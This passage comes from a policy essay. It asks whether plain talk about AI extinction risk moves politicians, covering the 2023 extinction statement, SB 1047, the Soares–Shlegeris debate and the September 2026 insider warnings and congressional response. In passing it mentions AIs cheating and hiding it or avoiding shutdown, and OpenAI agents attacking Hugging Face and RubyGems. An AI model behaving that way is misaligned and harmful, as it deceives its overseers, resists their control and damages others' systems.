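The best-known attempt to create such knowledge is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, the one-sentence warning about extinction that Sunak read out in his speech five months later. Its introduction says that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that one aim is to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who take them seriously. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn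 in Open Letter*, which draws on a New York Times report, counts more than 350 signatories and describes the statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had previously expressed concern only in private. That is decent evidence that some leaders had been holding back and that joining others made it easier to speak publicly.

Leahy told ABC News, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the statement showed it was now "common knowledge" that the threats were real. Among AI researchers this was roughly right. The statement also gave politicians such as Sunak something to cite, but they could learn much less from it about one another's views. A senator could see that Hinton was worried, but not whether other senators were. Only one of the first fifty names on the list belongs to a serving member of a national legislature, the US congressman Ted Lieu.

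The companies whose chief executives signed the statement kept building more powerful systems. This counts against any simple version of premise 3, in which frightened people act once they learn that others share their fear. But the statement did not ask anyone to stop, so the signatories did not break a promise.

### Public opinion

Politicians may also be wrong about voters. The last chapter asks elected officials to consider whether the rest of the world really opposes them, and cites the American poll on regulating AI and the British one on laws against superintelligence. In the British poll, 63 per cent of voters also supported banning AIs that can make smarter AIs.

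The British questions are closer to what the book proposes. An American who wants AI regulated as dangerous might have in mind rules like those for aircraft or medicines, which let companies keep making the product. Neither poll measures how much voters care. A person can support a ban when a pollster mentions it and never think about it when voting, and a politician who expects this isn't necessarily misreading the public.

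To show pluralistic ignorance, researchers would also have to ask politicians what they think voters want, and compare their answers with what voters say. These polls cover only voters. They make it harder to argue that a politician who warned about superintelligence would be defying public opinion. But the results are public, so a politician who has read them and still says nothing probably has some other reason.

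### Fear without agreement

People who share a fear can still disagree about what to do. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, told the New York Times that the 2023 statement was kept short to unite experts who might differ on specifics. The signatories included people who were building the technology and people who wanted them to stop. Grace makes the same point about alarms, writing that an alarm that persuades everybody to go and look is little comfort to someone who thinks it is time to jump out of the window. If all the reticent officials spoke up, they would still have to choose between safety tests, a pause and the book's international ban. Speaking up would not by itself produce an agreement, but a weaker form of premise 3 would still hold, because officials can hardly negotiate over a danger that none of them will mention.

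Competition is a harder problem. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #11* observes that a single actor can hardly stop the race even when the risk is to all of humanity, and quotes the familiar excuse, "if I don't build it, someone else will." Whether candour helps depends on what the competitors want. If two companies are both afraid, but each would keep going if the other stopped so that it could have the market to itself, both will race however honestly they talk. But if each would stop if it could be sure that the other would too, their main obstacle is doubt about each other, and they can reduce that doubt by saying openly that they are afraid.

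The same is true of the United States and China, except that neither can take the other's word for it, because a government that secretly hoped to race alone would also profess alarm. The last chapter cites an October 2023 document in which Xi Jinping called for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control", which Yudkowsky and Soares regard as a weak signal. Stronger statements from both governments might start talks, but an agreement would also need inspections. If the competitors would race regardless, premise 3 mostly fails.

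Some people speak openly about the danger but leave others to deal with it. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of Google's chief executive, who said the underlying risk was "actually pretty high" but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. Yudkowsky and Soares find that people in industry expect regulation to fix the problem, while most people in politics seem to expect the engineers to. This is closer to the seizure experiment than to the smoke-filled room, because the witnesses to the seizure could not be misled by seeing others stay calm. They held back while knowing that others could hear. More warnings would not necessarily help in such a case, because nobody has the job of acting on them.

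Finally, some silence reflects real doubt. The policy adviser who told Yudkowsky and Soares that Congress mostly did not believe the companies were working on superintelligence was describing people who were not hiding any fear. Premise 3 might still apply indirectly to some of them, if they doubt the danger because better-informed people seem relaxed about it. It would not apply to legislators who have heard the arguments and found them weak. If there are many such legislators, more candour could have the opposite effect from the one Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. A frightened official who suspects that colleagues secretly agree might learn from a secret ballot that hardly any of them do, and would then have more reason to keep quiet.

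## Whether speaking plainly works

Soares expects speaking candidly to reveal that others already agree. "People respond well when you speak to them with courage," he writes at the end of his essay for MIRI. He argues that listeners treat concern about extinction as shameful if the speaker seems embarrassed by it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker sounds matter-of-fact. Dinners and book endorsements are a mild test of this, because they don't require anyone to vote. A California bill of 2024 and the public warnings of September 2026 are harder tests, because politicians had to decide whether to act.

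### The California bill

A frank conversation contributed to SB 1047. *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post that draws mostly on anonymous supporters of the bill, describes a woman who was asked to explain AI risk to a state senator and worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office. A few months later, she heard that he had taken it to heart and was thinking hard about how he could help.

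The bill that reached the governor was modest. Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* explains that the amended version covered only models that cost $100 million or more to develop, and that it would mainly have made companies write and publish safety plans. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Soares had advised the bill's drafters, some of whom are his friends, to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction and to propose strong, enforceable regulation. One of those friends took the veto as proof that Soares was wrong, reasoning that the bill was slightly too controversial and that a slightly weaker one might have become law.

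Soares drew the opposite lesson, partly from what national politicians were saying about AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz had said that it would "set the U.S. behind China", and J.D. Vance that it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares thought they sounded as if they had heard a proposal to regulate an ordinary young industry and suspected the leading firms of wanting protection from competitors. He thinks the bill invited that suspicion because someone who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports, which made the request look "fishy".

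But Newsom, not Cruz or Vance, vetoed the bill. He said it did not go far enough in regulating the misuse of small models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this reason disingenuous in *Sad times for AI safety*. One of his readers replied that Newsom had given other reasons too, the best of them a demand for "empirical evidence and science". If Newsom wanted such evidence, a bill written openly about extinction would have needed more of it, as well as plainer words.

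Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, challenged Soares on this in the comments under the essay. He thought a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. He asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, and said it surely wouldn't have been the AI companies and venture capitalists who had lobbied against it and had probably persuaded Newsom.

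Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, not the same one with a few more restrictions. His version would have cited the scientists and industry leaders who describe the danger, and would have been designed to deal with it. He had no strong opinion on whether it would have passed. He remembers telling the drafters at the time that it was less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation, though he allows that this could be hindsight.

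The two men therefore disagree less about votes than they first seem to. Soares adds that Newsom's decision may have been partly chance, so a different bill might have done better than the one he vetoed. That is just as true of the weaker bill his friend wanted, and Newsom did later sign a weaker bill. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The friend looks right on the narrow question of how to get a bill through in California.

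Soares's larger complaint is about SB 1047's effect on the debate, which he rates as somewhere between neutral and quite bad. He thinks the bill may have helped turn Cruz, Vance and some leading Democrats against regulation. He also thinks it implied that annual safety reports could largely solve the problem, and that nobody could talk about AI killing everyone and still be taken seriously. Shlegeris thought the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, even if it fell far short of what was needed. They may both be right, because a modest law can reduce the risk while also giving people the wrong idea of the danger.

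Soares admits that he and his friend each took the veto of SB 1047 as confirming what they already thought, so it could not settle their disagreement. The friend later said that the endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were "slightly breaking" their picture of the Overton window, but remained unsure that the bill should have been bolder. The Overton window is the range of positions that people can voice in politics without losing standing. Even if frank talk works in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

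### Tone and timing

Shlegeris also objected to treating a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't share it, though he agreed that it helps not to seem ashamed of it. He thought this makes listeners wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and makes it harder for them to ask why the speaker believes it. He finds the habit annoying in other people, and admits that a blogger once criticised him for it after a talk. He recommends stating one's concerns plainly while showing which of them are easier to accept. For example, it is easier to persuade people that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take their things.

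Soares mostly agreed. He had originally advised people to share their concerns as if they were "obvious and sensible", and he later reworded the passage to tell speakers to remember how straightforward and widely supported the key points are. He doesn't want anyone to fake certainty, but he objects to people who think the danger is large and talk as if it were small. He gives "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" as one example of courageous speech. One of his examples of cowardly speech is saying that companies put civilization at risk "in some unlikely but extreme cases" while believing that the danger is substantial. Sunak used nearly the same phrase in 2023, though he may have meant it.

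People can speak plainly about the danger from AI without agreeing with the book. One commenter who rejects its central claim still endorsed the advice to speak plainly, and suggested that the plain position might be that the threat is real and society should do more about it. People can also speak plainly without being rude. Soares offers a script in which the speaker tells a senator that the senator needn't agree and that they can cooperate wherever their interests overlap.

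A deeper disagreement is about why politicians have become more willing to listen. Shlegeris thinks the Overton window in Washington moved "almost entirely as a result of AI capabilities getting better". Soares gives improved capabilities less weight. He began meeting congressional staff in the summer of 2023, and their reception was a major reason he told Yudkowsky that the world was ready for a book. His dinner with the frightened official took place before the release of OpenAI's o3 and of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that he says markedly changed the conversation. He also suspects that the window moved because blunt people had spent years presenting arguments and demonstrations to members of Congress.

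These dates don't rule out Shlegeris's explanation, because ChatGPT had been public for more than half a year by the summer of 2023. Soares also says that stories of AIs cheating and hiding it, or avoiding shutdown, have done at least as much to persuade people as gains in capability, and those stories are also a cause other than courage. By their own account, he and Yudkowsky were already speaking in earnest in 2015, when they got baffled looks. If they were equally blunt in both periods, something other than bluntness improved the reception. I think Shlegeris has the stronger case, though a legislator who is impressed by a chatbot may not start worrying about superintelligence until somebody brings it up.

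### The warnings of September 2026

In 2026 people inside the AI companies spoke plainly on a much larger scale. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training Anthropic's models, announced that he had resigned. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post in which he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity to leave.

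Colleagues still at Anthropic backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks wrote that it could happen in the next few years. Josh Engels, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told NBC that there were "no adults in the room", according to Tuoi Tre News' *More US lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Their quick response would make sense if some of them had been waiting for somebody else to speak, although many others had already spoken out in the July letter.

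Within days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action, as Solender reported for Axios in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders was openly proposing something close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

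Industry leaders also acted. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a three-part plan for slowing AI development and committed his company to the first part, which gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. The Express Tribune's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman immediately endorsed the plan.

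House leaders showed much less urgency. The House had four more working days before a six-week recess and the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats talked about taking up AI in 2027 if they won a majority. The Senate was somewhat more active. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Cruz was drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while the president opposed regulation.

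President Trump said on 10 September that he was not concerned about AI causing human extinction and that he was worried about losing to China. Four days later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the warnings were fear of data centres and of change, expressed in well-crafted tweets.

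### Credibility and suspicion

The ranking Democrat on a House committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that anyone who brings such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility". Officials who keep quiet for fear of sounding alarmist expect this reaction from colleagues. But the same lawmaker agreed that Congress needed a better grip on AI and supported the select committee, partly because it would save the lawmaker's staff the work of studying the subject. The warning lowered Coxon's standing with this lawmaker somewhat but didn't make the lawmaker oppose action.

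The lawmaker would say this only anonymously, which suggests that a Democrat with doubts about extinction had a reason to keep quiet that week. Social pressure can lead people to hide calm as well as fear, so a count of alarmed statements from September 2026 may overstate how alarmed Congress was, just as the earlier silence may have hidden some alarm.

Republicans were divided. According to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026), more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, although Trump had called the dangers a hoax. Five days later, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) quoted others who suspected a money grab. Cruz complained of "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to lock in their dominance. Senator Rick Scott said he had learned as governor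 that a company asking for regulation doesn't want competition. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen's *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026) also suggested that the companies' finances might be the real reason for a slowdown, and argued that mass panic is the worst setting for making policy.

Cruz's later remarks are a problem for Soares's account of SB 1047. Soares thought Cruz heard "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the firms they bind, because the bill's supporters would not say that AI might kill everyone. In September 2026 people at the leading companies said so in almost those words, but Cruz was still suspicious and talked about market dominance.

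Soares could reply with another remark that Scott made to Raw Story, that nobody with a family ought to be building a thing that will kill them. Listeners compare what speakers say with what they do, and an executive who warns of extinction but goes on building looks odd, just as a bill asking for annual reports did. Coxon is a cleaner test because he gave up his job and his equity, and the one legislator Solender quotes against him called him mistaken rather than greedy. However, Soares's list of courageous statements includes one by an imagined developer who says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence but that he is trying to build it anyway. Soares calls only the action a bit cowardly. A statement can therefore meet his standard and still fail to convince people because of who makes it.

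Cruz's record is mixed, but his position did change. In 2025 he said that the government should not put "artificial roadblocks" in the way of competition with China. By September 2026 he was drafting a law on catastrophic risks.

### What else had changed

The warnings came after several alarming incidents. OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 11 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had also attacked the software service RubyGems two months earlier. The same week, Anthropic said it had halted several efforts by scientists whose research could have led to biological weapons. Hawley's formal inquiry to OpenAI was about the Hugging Face attack, so it doesn't necessarily mean that he believes the warnings about extinction.

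The models were also far more capable than those of 2024, and an agent that can break into another company's systems is evidence of that. Shlegeris would presumably say that this is why anybody listened to Coxon. Reporters and politicians had further reasons to be interested, because an election was two months away and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The timing still suggests that the warnings had some effect. Many of the calls for action came within about three days of Coxon's post, and Solender credits it with starting the frenzy, while the incidents had been accumulating for longer. A reasonable guess is that the incidents made the warnings believable and the warnings gave politicians an occasion to respond, in which case neither would have had the same effect alone. One week of events is too little to tell how much each contributed.

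### Three months later

Sanders and Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and set up a federal department for AI. The bill had not become law by early December, when Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech and again asked for a pause and a ban.

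Amodei was still asking for legislation in November. In the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Soares had hoped plainer talk would avoid that charge.

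Some binding measures did exist, but they can hardly be credited to the September warnings. The Korea Daily reported on 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, that California had enacted a law on independent auditors for AI products, with OpenAI's support. Work on the law had almost certainly begun before the post. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to an October article in Lawfare. This was a harder restriction on a leading AI company than anything the warnings had produced, and it came under Trump, who says he has no fear of extinction. He may have had it in mind when he boasted that his administration had already stopped Amodei from doing "potentially bad" things.

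The events can be read hopefully or gloomily. Once insiders began to speak openly, the practice spread very quickly, reached both parties and brought a proposed ban on superintelligence before Congress. That is more than Soares could report in 2025. But the president was not persuaded, the suspicion of self-interest persisted, and none of the bills became law. The lack of a federal law is weak evidence against premise 4, because three months is a short time to pass one, especially with a long recess and an election. The next Congress will be a better test. In November Casar said that one of its priorities should be a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.
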